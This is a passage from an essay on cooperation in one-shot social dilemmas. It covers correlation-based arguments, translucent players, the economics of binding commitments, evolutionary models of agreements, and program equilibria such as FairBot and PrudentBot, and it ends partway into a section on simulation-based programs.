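The argument depends most on its second step, which assumes that if the members of S cooperate slightly more often, the other parties will expect more cooperation from them by the same amount. Christiano calls this the diciest part of his argument. He models the other party as not knowing which member of S it is facing but having correct beliefs about S as a whole. But the other party may not be able to reason accurately about people who overthink things, even if it knows it is facing one.

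Let t be the rise in the other party's estimate for each point of real change in S, and let r now be how much likelier it becomes to cooperate for each point its estimate rises. The condition then becomes

E[CK] / (E[C] × E[K]) < r × t × b/c.

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.9 when r = 0.9 and t = 0.5, so even the impartial player, whose ratio is one, should defect. At that ratio, she should cooperate only if r × t exceeds one half, however large S is and however much she cares about its members. The argument therefore doesn't require accurate predictions about individuals, but it does require a fairly accurate prediction about the group.

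A constant error does no harm. People in the experiments with strangers expected cooperation too often, but an estimate that is always ten points too high can still rise and fall with the truth. An estimate that barely depends on the group is a more serious problem. The small-talk students mostly expected partners to choose as they themselves had. Predictors like them would base their estimate for S on themselves, so t could be close to zero.

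The argument also depends on how the other party turns its estimate into a choice. If it cooperates whenever it thinks she is more likely than not to cooperate, raising its estimate from 70% to 70.1% does not change its choice. The argument still works if she is unsure what cut-offs the other parties use. If the cut-offs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, that rise will change the choice of one party in a thousand, which is the response that Christiano's third step assumes. But if she has good reason to think that nearly all of them use a cut-off of 50% and already put her chance of cooperating at 70%, r is close to zero.

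Her decision theory also affects how plausible the assumption is. Suppose the other party formed its estimate by watching past members of S, and she has seen the same record. An evidential agent takes the record as given, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what the other party believes. An updateless agent doesn't take the record as given, so her choice of policy is still evidence about what it would contain. Christiano finds his assumption much more plausible for the updateless agent, though he thinks it may be wrong even for her. If the other party reasons badly about S, he would widen the set, possibly to include versions of these players that could not logically exist. It is hard to say what it would mean to care about such players, or how she would estimate C for them.

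Learning more may also weaken the links. Finnveden points out in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) that some kinds of evidence would predictably lead agents to estimate very small correlations with each other. A proportional fall in every link changes little in a large enough universe, but it matters in a set of 1,000 because an agent's C for herself stays at one. If C falls from 0.01 to 0.001 for everyone else, the K she needs rises from 0.08 to 0.33.

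The other party also needs a reason to reciprocate. Christiano thinks the best reason is that it expects the first party to be more likely to cooperate if it does, so that each side in effect follows the policy "cooperate if the other uses a policy like this one". He expects this to get started only when both sides have sufficiently impartial values, find the argument persuasive, and know enough about each other to verify both facts. The other party therefore does not need to predict the first party's choice, but it must recognise what kind of person the first party is, and a selfish player would gain by being mistaken for an impartial one.

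Christiano thinks the argument may often justify cooperation between impartial updateless agents. But he says some of the correlations and frequencies it depends on seem almost impossible to assess, and the analysis only slightly affects his own views. The algebra is sound given its assumptions, but his caution seems right because nobody has measured t or C for anything like these agents.

### Players who think a change of mind would show

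Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, try to explain why people cooperate in one-shot games with strangers. Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, meaning that if one player changes her strategy, the others keep theirs. Capraro and Halpern instead assume that a player who intends to cooperate believes her partner might notice if she switched to defecting, perhaps by sensing her guilt. Gauthier also describes people as translucent, but he means that they reveal their dispositions, not a change of plan.

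A player in this model has two beliefs. She thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability β if she sticks to her intention. She also thinks that if she switches, her partner will notice with probability α and defect in response. Her expected payoffs are then

- βb − c if she cooperates, and
- (1 − α)βb if she defects, because the chance that her partner cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β.

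As Capraro and Halpern show in a longer version of the paper, cooperating is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

In the running example, αβ must be at least one half. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.7, she expects 0.4 points by cooperating and 0.28 by defecting, so she cooperates. If α is only 0.6, she expects 0.56 by defecting, so she defects. Even if she is certain that her partner will cooperate, she needs at least an even chance that he would notice a switch. If the benefit is ten times the cost, αβ need only reach 0.1, so α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 are enough.

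She believes her partner is more likely, by αβ, to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects, so αβ is her estimate of R. The model therefore requires as much prediction as reciprocity did. It adds the possibility that people cooperate because they overestimate how well others can read them. Capraro and Halpern stress that their results don't depend on what the partner would actually do.

The condition fits several patterns in laboratory behaviour, provided that the population contains people with a wide range of values of α and β. For example, people cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. In one experiment that Capraro and Halpern cite, close to 80% cooperated when the benefit was ten times the cost. Some rival theories cannot explain this rate. In the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better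 options more often, so fewer than half should cooperate, however large the benefit.

The model also reproduces the observed patterns in three other games. In public goods games, people contribute more to a shared pot when the return is higher and when the group is larger. In price competition, firms are less likely to charge the highest price when there are more of them or when the lowest permitted price is higher. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical luggage, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. They cooperate less as the bonus grows.

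Shafir and Tversky found that about 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they did not know. Translucency, the chance that the other player detects a change of mind and reacts to it, explains the difference, because a player who has already chosen cannot react. It does not explain the roughly 10% who cooperated even when they knew the other player's choice.

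Other theories also fit much of this evidence. Charness and Rabin assume that people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, and Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that this assumption accounts for all the patterns in the four games. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) propose that people treat their own choices as evidence about what like-minded players will do. This explanation relies on similarity rather than reciprocity. It would also explain Shafir and Tversky's result, because once a player knows what the other did, her own choice is no longer evidence about it. Capraro and Halpern do not claim theirs is the only right explanation and expect that several factors contribute.

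A direct measurement of α would help to separate these explanations, but Capraro and Halpern had only indirect evidence for it. Gilovich and colleagues found that people overestimate how well others can discern their feelings and that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Pictures of watching eyes make people give more in public goods games and litter less, perhaps because they feel more visible.

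Many laboratory games are anonymous and played over computers, so a partner cannot notice a change of mind and the true α is zero. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they are "arguably inappropriate". These beliefs could persist for a long time, because someone who always cooperates never finds out whether her partner would have noticed a switch to defection.

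This makes the model more useful for predicting what other people will do than for deciding what to do oneself. A translucent player who learned the true α would often stop cooperating. The combined estimate from experiments in which strangers talked first suggests an α of at most about 0.19 face to face. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than five times the cost, even for a player certain that her partner would otherwise cooperate. Two civilisations meeting through a wormhole have no shared habits or facial expressions to go by, so their α could be much lower.

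### Selfish players, small gains and particular bargains

For a purely selfish player, Christiano's condition reduces to E[C] > c/b when the other party reciprocates fully and its estimate follows the truth. E[C] is then R, the amount by which her cooperating raises her own chance of receiving help through the prediction. R must exceed one half in the running example, so pooling gains her nothing. Christiano thinks that cooperation with selfish agents, or with agents who update on what they know, probably requires the other side to simulate them in some detail. A selfish player might still cooperate because she overestimates α, but the other party could not rely on her to continue.

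Small gains from cooperation leave little room for error. If the benefit is only 1.1 times the cost, even an impartial player, with a ratio of one, should cooperate only if r × t exceeds about 0.91. Uncertainty about whether other agents exist reduces the gains further. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent invest in each other's goals, with returns that grow as the square root of the investment. As the probability each type assigns to the other's existence falls, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of that probability, or more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

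Pooling also discards information that many bargains need. Bill's blue cap is worth giving away because Rose wants a blue one. Suppose Bill can tell only that his partner belongs to a group in which half the people value a blue cap twice as much as he does and the other half don't value it at all. The group's average value for the cap is the same as Bill's, so giving it away produces no gain on average, even though a swap with Rose would have left both better off.

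When the two sides have different things to offer, they must also choose the same terms. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. They choose at the same time, and each thinks that following a joint plan makes the other 50 percentage points likelier to follow it. Alice gains on average only if the plan has Bob send more than $2, and Bob gains only if he sends less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents. If the increase in likelihood were 45 points instead of 50, the acceptable sums would run only from about $2.22 to $2.25, and below about 44.7 points no sum would benefit both. Two parties who know little about each other would have to choose the same acceptable sum without communicating.

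## Deciding when to arrange a binding commitment

Between selfish strangers, prediction alone supports cooperation only when the benefit of help is several times its cost. In the running example the benefit is only twice the cost, so a party may do better by accepting the arrangement cost k to bind both sides. This makes sense if she doubts the other party enough and the agreement would deter him from defecting.

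### Comparing a prediction with the price of an agreement

Suppose a reciprocator gives probability x to the other party's cooperation. If she cooperates on the strength of that prediction, she expects xb − c. Under an agreement that reliably binds both sides, she gets b − c − k. She should therefore arrange the agreement when

k < b(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the help she would expect to miss out on because he might defect. With k = 0.2, she should arrange an agreement whenever x is below 0.9. Above 0.9, she would give up more to arrange the agreement than she would expect to gain from it.

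She can also defect, which earns her nothing if the other party defects too. So k must also be below b − c, which is one point here. This is the stricter limit when x is below one half, because she would then expect to lose by cooperating based on her prediction.

| x | Expected payoff from cooperating on the prediction | Most she should pay for a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 1 |
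| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

About 66% of the students in the small-talk experiment cooperated. To arrange a binding commitment, a reciprocator who knew only that rate should be willing to give up over two thirds of what she could gain from mutual cooperation.

Suppose someone is willing to exploit the other party and thinks he will cooperate with probability x whatever she does. She expects xb from defecting, so she prefers the agreement only when k < b(1 − x) − c. With k = 0.2, x must be below 0.4. At x = 0.6 she would refuse an agreement that a reciprocator would accept. Refusing an agreement when k is small is therefore some evidence of bad intentions, though a reciprocator who is almost certain of her partner would also refuse, because she would gain less than k from the agreement.

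Before arranging an agreement, she has to estimate whether he will accept it, rather than whether he would cooperate without one. Acceptance should be more common, since even a selfish partner gains a point from a binding agreement that he gives up nothing to arrange, and gains nothing from mutual defection. Suppose she must give up k = 0.2 points before hearing his answer, and both defect if he refuses. If he accepts with probability 0.8, she expects 0.6 points, which is better than relying on her prediction whenever x is below 0.8.

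She can bind some people and not others. Suppose k is 0.2 and she puts x at 0.95 for half the people she deals with and at 0.5 for the rest. She averages 0.45 points if she cooperates with all of them without an agreement, 0.8 if she binds them all, and 0.85 if she binds only the doubtful half.

### What makes an agreement bind

A commitment has to change what a party gains by defecting, and money spent only to look sincere does not do that.

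Suppose a player gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating. If she publicly burns 1.5 points, she loses them whatever she does next, so she still gets one point more by defecting. If she instead deposits 1.5 points with someone who will return them only if she cooperates, defecting leaves her half a point worse off than cooperating. Burning the points may persuade others that she is sincere, if sincere people are more willing to do it, but only the deposit gives her a new reason to cooperate.

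The deposit holder must also find out if she defects. Let F be the penalty and d the chance that someone detects a defection and collects the penalty. The agreement deters her when

dF > c.

With a penalty of F = 1.5 and a chance of detection of d = 0.5, she expects to lose only 0.75 by defecting, so the agreement does not bind her. It would bind her if the penalty rose to 2.5, for an expected loss of 1.25, or if the chance of detection rose to 0.8, for an expected loss of 1.2.

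Mistaken accusations weaken the deterrent. If the holder also penalises a cooperator with probability e, the condition becomes (d − e)F > c. With F = 2.5, d = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the left-hand side is only 0.75, so the agreement fails again. A cooperator would also expect to lose half a point in undeserved penalties.

*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* proposes two remedies for deception: raising the probability of detection and raising the penalty for defection. Its example of easy detection is a lease. If rent is due on the first of the month, a tenant knows that her landlord can tell by the next day whether she has paid. Detection is harder with a promise such as "I will help you", because it is unclear what would count as breaking it.

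One way to create a penalty is a deposit, which can work without a court if both sides trust whoever holds it and can afford to tie up more than c/d. Another is an enforceable contract, which requires no money in advance but usually needs an authority with power over both sides. As Krellner and Han (2025) point out in *Words are not Wind*, a defector will be reluctant to pay compensation.

Delegation removes the option of defecting instead of penalizing it. A player can hand her choice to an official or a machine with instructions to cooperate on the agreed terms. She is bound only if she cannot withdraw those instructions or persuade the delegate to ignore them.

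Reputation enforces an agreement because people who default lose future partners. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that many agreements hold only because people who cheat would lose future agreements worth more than the immediate gain. In the running example with k = 0.2, each future agreement is worth 0.8 points. The prospect of losing two such agreements is enough to deter a default if everyone hears about it, but at least three must be at stake if people hear about defaults only half the time.

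The penalty for defecting can also be internal, such as guilt. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* develops Robert Frank's suggestion that morality evolved to help people commit themselves to otherwise irrational behaviour. Someone who feels guilty about defecting always detects her own defection, but an outsider may struggle to judge how much the guilt would hurt her.

Neither a shared court nor reputation can bind the two wormhole players. Each side could still penalise its own player for breaking an agreement, but this would help only if the other side could check that the threat was real.

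### Two ways to free-ride on an agreement

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a population in which some people offer agreements and others take advantage of them. A *proposer* offers an agreement before a single prisoner's dilemma and pays to arrange it. Anyone who accepts and then defects must compensate her. If the other player refuses, the proposer declines to play and both get nothing, as they would if both defected.

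Their main example has the same benefit and cost as the running example, with an arrangement cost of 0.25 and compensation of 4.

| Strategy | Behaviour when offered an agreement | Behaviour without one | Its payoff against a proposer | The proposer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | accepts and cooperates | does not play | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Cooperator | accepts and cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 0.75 |
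| Defector | refuses | defects | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | accepts and defects | defects | −2 | 2.75 |
| Commitment free-rider | accepts and cooperates | defects | 1 | 0.75 |

When two proposers meet, only one has to pay to arrange the agreement, so each pays half the cost on average. The fake committer hopes to escape the consequences of breaking the agreement. The commitment free-rider keeps his word but never pays to arrange an agreement himself.

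Han and colleagues asked when proposers would do better than each kind of opponent in a population split evenly between the two. They found two conditions:

- the arrangement cost must be below 2(b − c)/3, or about 0.67 in the running example;
- the compensation must exceed c plus three quarters of the arrangement cost, or about 1.19 with an arrangement cost of 0.25.

Commitment free-riders limit how high the arrangement cost can be. They get one point from each proposer they meet and nothing from each other, so they average 0.5 in an even mix of the two. Proposers average about 0.81 if the arrangement cost is 0.25, but only 0.475 if it is 0.7. Compensation must be high enough to stop fake committers from profiting from the proposers' cooperation. If a proposer can collect compensation only some of the time, the average amount she receives must reach that minimum. With compensation set at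 4, she must collect it from about 30% of defaulters.

The researchers then simulated a population of 100 people who had a weak tendency to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally switched strategy at random. When agreements cost little to arrange, the population consisted of proposers most of the time. Unconditional cooperators sometimes replaced them, because they got the same benefits without paying for agreements. Defectors, fake committers or free-riders then exploited the cooperators until proposers returned. Once the compensation was high enough, raising it further made little difference. When the arrangement cost exceeded its limit, free-riders took over, followed by defectors.

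Punishing defectors without a prior agreement was less efficient than arranging agreements when costs were low. At a cost of about 0.05, the penalty had to be about 14 to achieve the same level of cooperation. But punishment worked better than agreements when arrangement costs and penalties were both large, because it also penalized free-riders, who avoid penalties under an agreement by keeping their word.

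These results concern which habits spread through imitation. In a single encounter, however, a proposer who makes an agreement with a free-rider gets 0.75 points, whereas both would get nothing without one. But both parties may hold back, each hoping the other will give up points to arrange the agreement, and so never make one.

Sharing the cost largely solves this problem. In another version of the model, proposers refuse to play unless the other party pays half. The arrangement cost can then be as high as 2(b − c), and the compensation need only exceed c plus a quarter of that cost. In the running example, each side could pay up to one point, the same limit on k as for a party comparing an agreement with mutual defection. Voluntary payment worked slightly better only when agreements cost almost nothing.

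### Paying only when in doubt

Relatives and close friends often manage without contracts, and asking them for a promise may suggest distrust. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) therefore adds a strategy that first predicts what the other party will do. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it cooperates with predicted cooperators and defects against predicted defectors. Otherwise it proposes an agreement.

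In the main simulations, the benefit was four times the cost (b = 4, c = 1), the arrangement cost was 2 and the compensation was 4. The population again had 100 members. Confidence was equally likely to take any value from zero to one, and the probability that a prediction was correct equalled the confidence in it. An arrangement cost of 2 is the limit for these payoffs in the 2013 model, and free-riders did replace the pure proposers.

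The conditional strategy did best with an intermediate threshold. If the threshold was too low, the strategy acted on poor predictions and was exploited by free-riders and defectors, and if it was too high, the strategy arranged agreements it did not need. The best threshold fell as agreements became more expensive or predictions more accurate, and it hardly depended on the compensation. The strategy improved cooperation most where ordinary agreements were weak because they were expensive or provided too little compensation.

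Even with prediction, when the arrangement cost rose to 3, the population spent 48% of its time as commitment free-riders and only 17% as conditional proposers.

The exact thresholds are a poor guide for a real party. One of the cases Han and colleagues illustrate has a threshold of 0.28, so the strategy acts on some predictions that are right less than a third of the time. With only two choices, it would do better to assume the opposite of such a prediction. The researchers call the predictor in these simulations very inefficient. The model also favours the conditional strategy by assuming that a pure proposer always makes the first offer and pays for it, because the conditional player is still working out her prediction.

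Their additional simulations with better predictors use the running example's payoffs and are more informative. With a strong agreement available (arrangement cost 0.25, compensation 4), relying on prediction alone was worthwhile if accuracy never fell below 0.9. With a weak one (arrangement cost 1, compensation 2), it was worthwhile even if accuracy sometimes fell as low as 0.6. The simple comparison gives a similar answer. At k = 0.25, she should arrange an agreement when x is below 0.875, and at k = 1 she has nothing to gain from one.

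### Agreements that only reputation enforces

Krellner and Han removed the compensation. In their model, two people meet and each decides whether to offer to commit. They form an agreement only if both offer, and each then gives up some payoff for it. Everyone watches what they do next, and thinks well of someone who cooperates under an agreement and badly of someone who defects under one, but ignores what people do without an agreement.

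This last rule avoids a weakness in earlier models of reputation. If observers judge every refusal to help, a person who refuses to help a cheat may lose her good reputation among people who think well of the cheat. In Krellner and Han's model, she can decline the agreement and defect without anyone judging her.

People in the model can commit always, never or only with partners they trust. They can also cooperate always, never or only under an agreement, which makes nine strategies in all. The simulated population had 100 members, none of whom committed or cooperated at the start. In the standard case, observers misread a choice 1% of the time. More than 70% of choices were cooperative for almost all values at which

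b − c > k.

In the running example, k would have to be below one point, the same limit as in the shared-cost version of the 2013 model. In one set of simulations with k = 1, cooperation died out when b was 1.5. When b was 5.5, the most common strategy was to commit only with trusted partners and then keep the agreement.

Cooperation declined somewhat when its benefits were very large compared with the cost of an agreement. Careful people sometimes refused honest partners because observers made mistakes. More trusting people missed fewer opportunities and became more common as benefits grew, which gave fakers more people to exploit. Krellner and Han suggest that spending more on agreements, as people do at an extravagant wedding, might help, but people in their model could not choose how much to spend.

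They also assumed that everyone sees every choice and knows without error whether an agreement exists. Reputation may work much less well without these assumptions, and it cannot restrain someone who has no later partners to lose. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) found that non-binding signals alone could not sustain cooperation in a model of an anonymous, well-mixed population, but could when the population's structure limited who met whom.

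*Commitment & cooperation in social dilemmas with diverse individual preferences* recommends combining reputation with agreements that take less effort to arrange. It also advises increasing the penalty for defaulting, for example by telling many members of a community when someone defaults.

### When people choose to commit

Some experiments have tested agreements with real consequences. Han and colleagues cite research on deposit-refund schemes, including Cherry and McEvoy's 2013 experiment on environmental agreements, as part of the evidence that reliable agreements can produce high levels of cooperation. Experiments on what makes people willing to commit have focused on signals.

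In *Social metacognition drives willingness to commit* (2023), 48 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could pay to signal their intentions. They were more willing to pay when they were less confident in their predictions of the other player. In a second experiment, with 31 participants, making other people's actions harder to predict increased willingness to pay. Participants had some insight into how accurate their predictions were, which they would need to pay only when in doubt. These results fit the rule that an agreement is worth more when the other player's choice is uncertain, but the samples were small, and participants were paying for a signal of intent, which need not change the payoff from defecting.

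Signals can also help cooperative people find each other. Lang et al. (2023) ran four preregistered studies with 1,440 Americans, using a public goods game in which groups competed for resources. Costly signals brought the more cooperative participants together.

However, more expensive signals were not always more informative. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* (Lang, Ružičková and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of signals of various costs, with 2,223 participants. According to a summary by the research team, LEVYNA, expensive signals distinguished cooperators from selfish people more clearly under time pressure, but they did not consistently predict later behavior. When participants had longer to think, cooperators were more likely to choose cheap signals, and these predicted later cooperation more reliably. Someone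 who receives a signal should therefore consider whether the sender chose it quickly or after deliberation, as well as what it cost.

Talk without commitment can make people too confident. In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* (Bruttel and Petrishcheva, 2024), 144 participants in Potsdam played a prisoner's dilemma once without communicating, then again with a new partner after a five-minute online chat. They could write anything that did not reveal who they were, but they were not bound by what they wrote.

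| | Without communication | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who cooperated | 44% | – | 64% |
| Participants who thought their partner more likely to cooperate than defect | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty about that judgment | 70% | 77% | 89% |

The chat increased cooperation, but expectations rose even higher. Since 86% of participants expected cooperation and only 64% of partners cooperated, at least 22% of the predictions were wrong. Bruttel and Petrishcheva acknowledge that some of the added certainty may reflect optimism about the partner rather than confidence in the prediction. After the game, participants estimated an average 79% chance that their partner had cooperated, which was still 15 points too high.

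Overconfidence of this kind could make people refuse agreements that are worth having. With the running example's payoffs, a reciprocator who estimated x at 0.79 would give up at most 0.42 points for a binding agreement. If x were actually 0.64, the agreement would be worth up to 0.72 points, and she would be wrong to refuse it if it required giving up 0.5.

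## Writing a policy that returns cooperation for cooperation

A party that decides to arrange a commitment must still choose its terms. Suppose each side can read the other's commitment without error and cares only about its own payoff. In the running example, three commitments look cooperative, but one of them gives the other party no reason to cooperate.

### Three ways to commit to cooperating

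An *unconditional commitment* binds her to cooperate whatever he does. It removes her temptation to defect but not his, so he defects and she loses a point.

A *promise to reciprocate* binds her to do whatever he does. If he moves first and she can see his move, he gets one point by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so he cooperates and she does too. Hume's farmers needed such a promise. If the farmer whose corn ripens first could bind himself to return the favour, his neighbour would have a reason to help him. But when both choose at the same time, she has no move to copy.

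A *matching commitment* binds her to cooperate with anyone who has made the same commitment and to defect against everyone else. Her choice depends on his commitment, which she can check before either of them moves. Two people who have made this commitment get one point each, and neither has to predict or watch the other's choice.

| Her commitment | His best response | Her payoff | His payoff | What she must know | What he must know |
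|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | defect | −1 | +2 | nothing about him | that she is committed |
| Promise to reciprocate (he moves first) | cooperate | +1 | +1 | his move | her promise |
| Matching (simultaneous choice) | make the same commitment | +1 | +1 | whether he has made it | her commitment and its terms |

Apart from the arrangement cost k, a matching commitment never leaves her worse off than defecting would. She gets one point instead of nothing from people who have made it too, and she treats everyone else exactly as a defector would. If a share m of the people she may meet have made the same commitment, she should make it when

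m(b − c) > k.

With k = 0.2, she breaks even at one partner in five. She can also change the odds by committing first and letting him see it. He then gets one point if he makes the same commitment and nothing otherwise, so he should follow whenever arranging it takes less than one point from him. Trade-like policies come naturally to parties who can commit because each party's commitment gives the other a reason to make one, and neither gives anything away to people who refuse.

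### Howard's conditional strategies

Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing in advance to a choice that depends on what the other side does. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, credit Howard's 1971 book on metagames with the first study of such commitments in the prisoner's dilemma. They describe a metagame as a game in which one player picks a fixed action and the other can make her action depend on it.

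In the prisoner's dilemma she has four conditional strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy him or do the opposite of what he does. If she is certain to copy, he does best by cooperating and both get a point. But once he has settled on cooperating, she would get two points by switching to "always defect". If she can still switch, he should expect her to, and they both defect. Copying helps only if she binds herself to it before he chooses.

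He can remove her temptation by making his action depend on her whole strategy. Suppose he cooperates if her strategy is to copy him and defects if it is anything else. She now gets one point by copying and at most zero by any other strategy. He can't do better against her copying, since if he defected, she would too, and he would get nothing. Both therefore cooperate, even though neither committed first. In a matching commitment, both players make their actions depend on the other's strategy in this way.

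### Policies that wait for each other

If both players make their actions depend on the other's action, their rules may not determine what happens. Bastianello and Ismail give the example of two people planning a holiday. One will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home. Whatever they do, one of them breaks her rule. If each will instead go exactly when the other does, both going and both staying at home fit the rules, as with two of Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

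In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player or do the opposite, which gives 16 pairs of strategies. In twelve of these, at least one player has a fixed action, so there is exactly one outcome. If both players copy each other, they could both cooperate or both defect. If both do the opposite of the other, one cooperates and the other defects, but either player could be the one who cooperates. In the remaining two pairs, one player copies and the other does the opposite, and no outcome is consistent with both strategies.

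Bastianello and Ismail add a rule for choosing among consistent outcomes. If one consistent outcome is at least as good for everyone as every other, the players get that one. Otherwise there is a disagreement, and each player gets the worst payoff in the game. Under this rule, two players who copy each other both cooperate. Neither gains by switching, because always cooperating would still give her one point, always defecting would give her zero, and doing the opposite of the other player would cause a disagreement.

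However, somebody has to enforce the added rule. In the running example, the worst payoff is −1, and no pair of moves gives −1 to both players, so an outsider would have to impose it. Bastianello and Ismail suggest a trusted third party or a shared understanding of what to do in a disagreement, such as tossing a coin, but the wormhole players have neither. With four or more players, the rule can also sustain any combination of actions, including bad ones, because any player who deviates alone can trigger a disagreement.

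Matching commitments avoid some of this trouble, since they depend on commitments rather than actions. But a matching commitment has to refer to itself. If two people sign copies of one document, "anyone who has made this commitment" is clear enough. If each has written a separate commitment, she must decide whether his counts as the same as hers, and hers may count as the same under his terms only if his counts as the same under hers.

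### Programs that compare their text

Game theorists made this problem precise by having each player submit a computer program that receives the other program's source code and outputs its player's move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, as long as the other side can inspect them.

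Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, but Preston McAfee had already described the simplest solution in 1984, and J. V. Howard in 1988. This solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

This program never runs the other one, so it can't get caught in a loop. It needs its own text for the comparison. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, explains that we can either give each program access to its own code or write it so that it can reproduce that code, a trick known as a quine. If both players submit the program, each gets one point. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most zero, so neither has a reason to change.

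The weakness is that the two texts must be identical. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The rules mean the same thing, yet the two programs defect against each other. An extra space in one program would also make them defect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same one.

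Suppose ten versions of the program are equally common. Each cooperates only with its own version, so a player who submits one expects 0.1 points from a random encounter. With k = 0.2, she would do better to defect and avoid the arrangement cost. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". The player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but she would have to work out herself, in advance, which programs to include.

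Looser comparisons of text are easier to cheat. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, took part in a tournament of such programs in which many entries cooperated if they found a string meant to signal cooperation. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words other programs were looking for but defected anyway.

### Programs that look for a proof

A program could run the other program and copy its move, so that differences in wording wouldn't matter. If she submits such a program first and he then replies, it works as a promise to reciprocate. If both submit one, her program runs his, which runs hers, and so on, and neither ever produces a move.

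Barasz and colleagues designed a program called *FairBot*, building on unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. Without running the other program, FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot if FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, because it then cooperates only when the other program does.

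Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though the old circularity seems to make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection consistent. They cooperate because of a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. For any statement P, if a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

To apply the theorem, call the two programs A and B and let P be the statement that both cooperate.

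1. A cooperates if it can find a proof that B cooperates. The system can prove this by inspecting A's code. It can prove the same about B.
2. If there is a proof of P, there is also a proof that A cooperates and a proof that B cooperates.
3. Each program would then find the proof it is looking for, so both would cooperate. The system has now proved "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
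5. The search therefore succeeds in both programs, and both cooperate.

The theorem implies that a reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This may look like a trick, because one might expect such a system to prove it for every statement. The usual argument starts by building a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P".

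1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L, it can prove P.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true.
3. That is exactly what L means, so the system has just proved L.
4. Since it has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable. Combining the two again, it proves P.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs may use different limits. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, to verify the result for a specific proof system.

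FairBot is much less brittle than exact matching. It cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system. But its success depends on which proof it looks for, because the argument doesn't rely on cooperation being the better outcome. If two programs defect whenever they find a proof that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, then by the same reasoning both defect.

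Duclaux and colleagues showed that, in their proof system, when one of these more trusting programs meets FairBot, the trusting program cooperates and FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other. The same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the running example's payoffs, the trusting program loses one point and FairBot gains two. A policy that cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect can therefore be exploited even by a program designed to be fair.

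Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed a simpler search in 2022. Their program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other agent will too. When the other agent is a copy of the program, the two halves of that statement are identical, so the proof is trivial and does not require Löb's theorem.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets one point when it could have had two by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the same program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

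The proofs are hard to find in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about the other party. Filan acknowledges that it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

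### Programs that sometimes cooperate without looking

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop the loop that arises when two programs run each other. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

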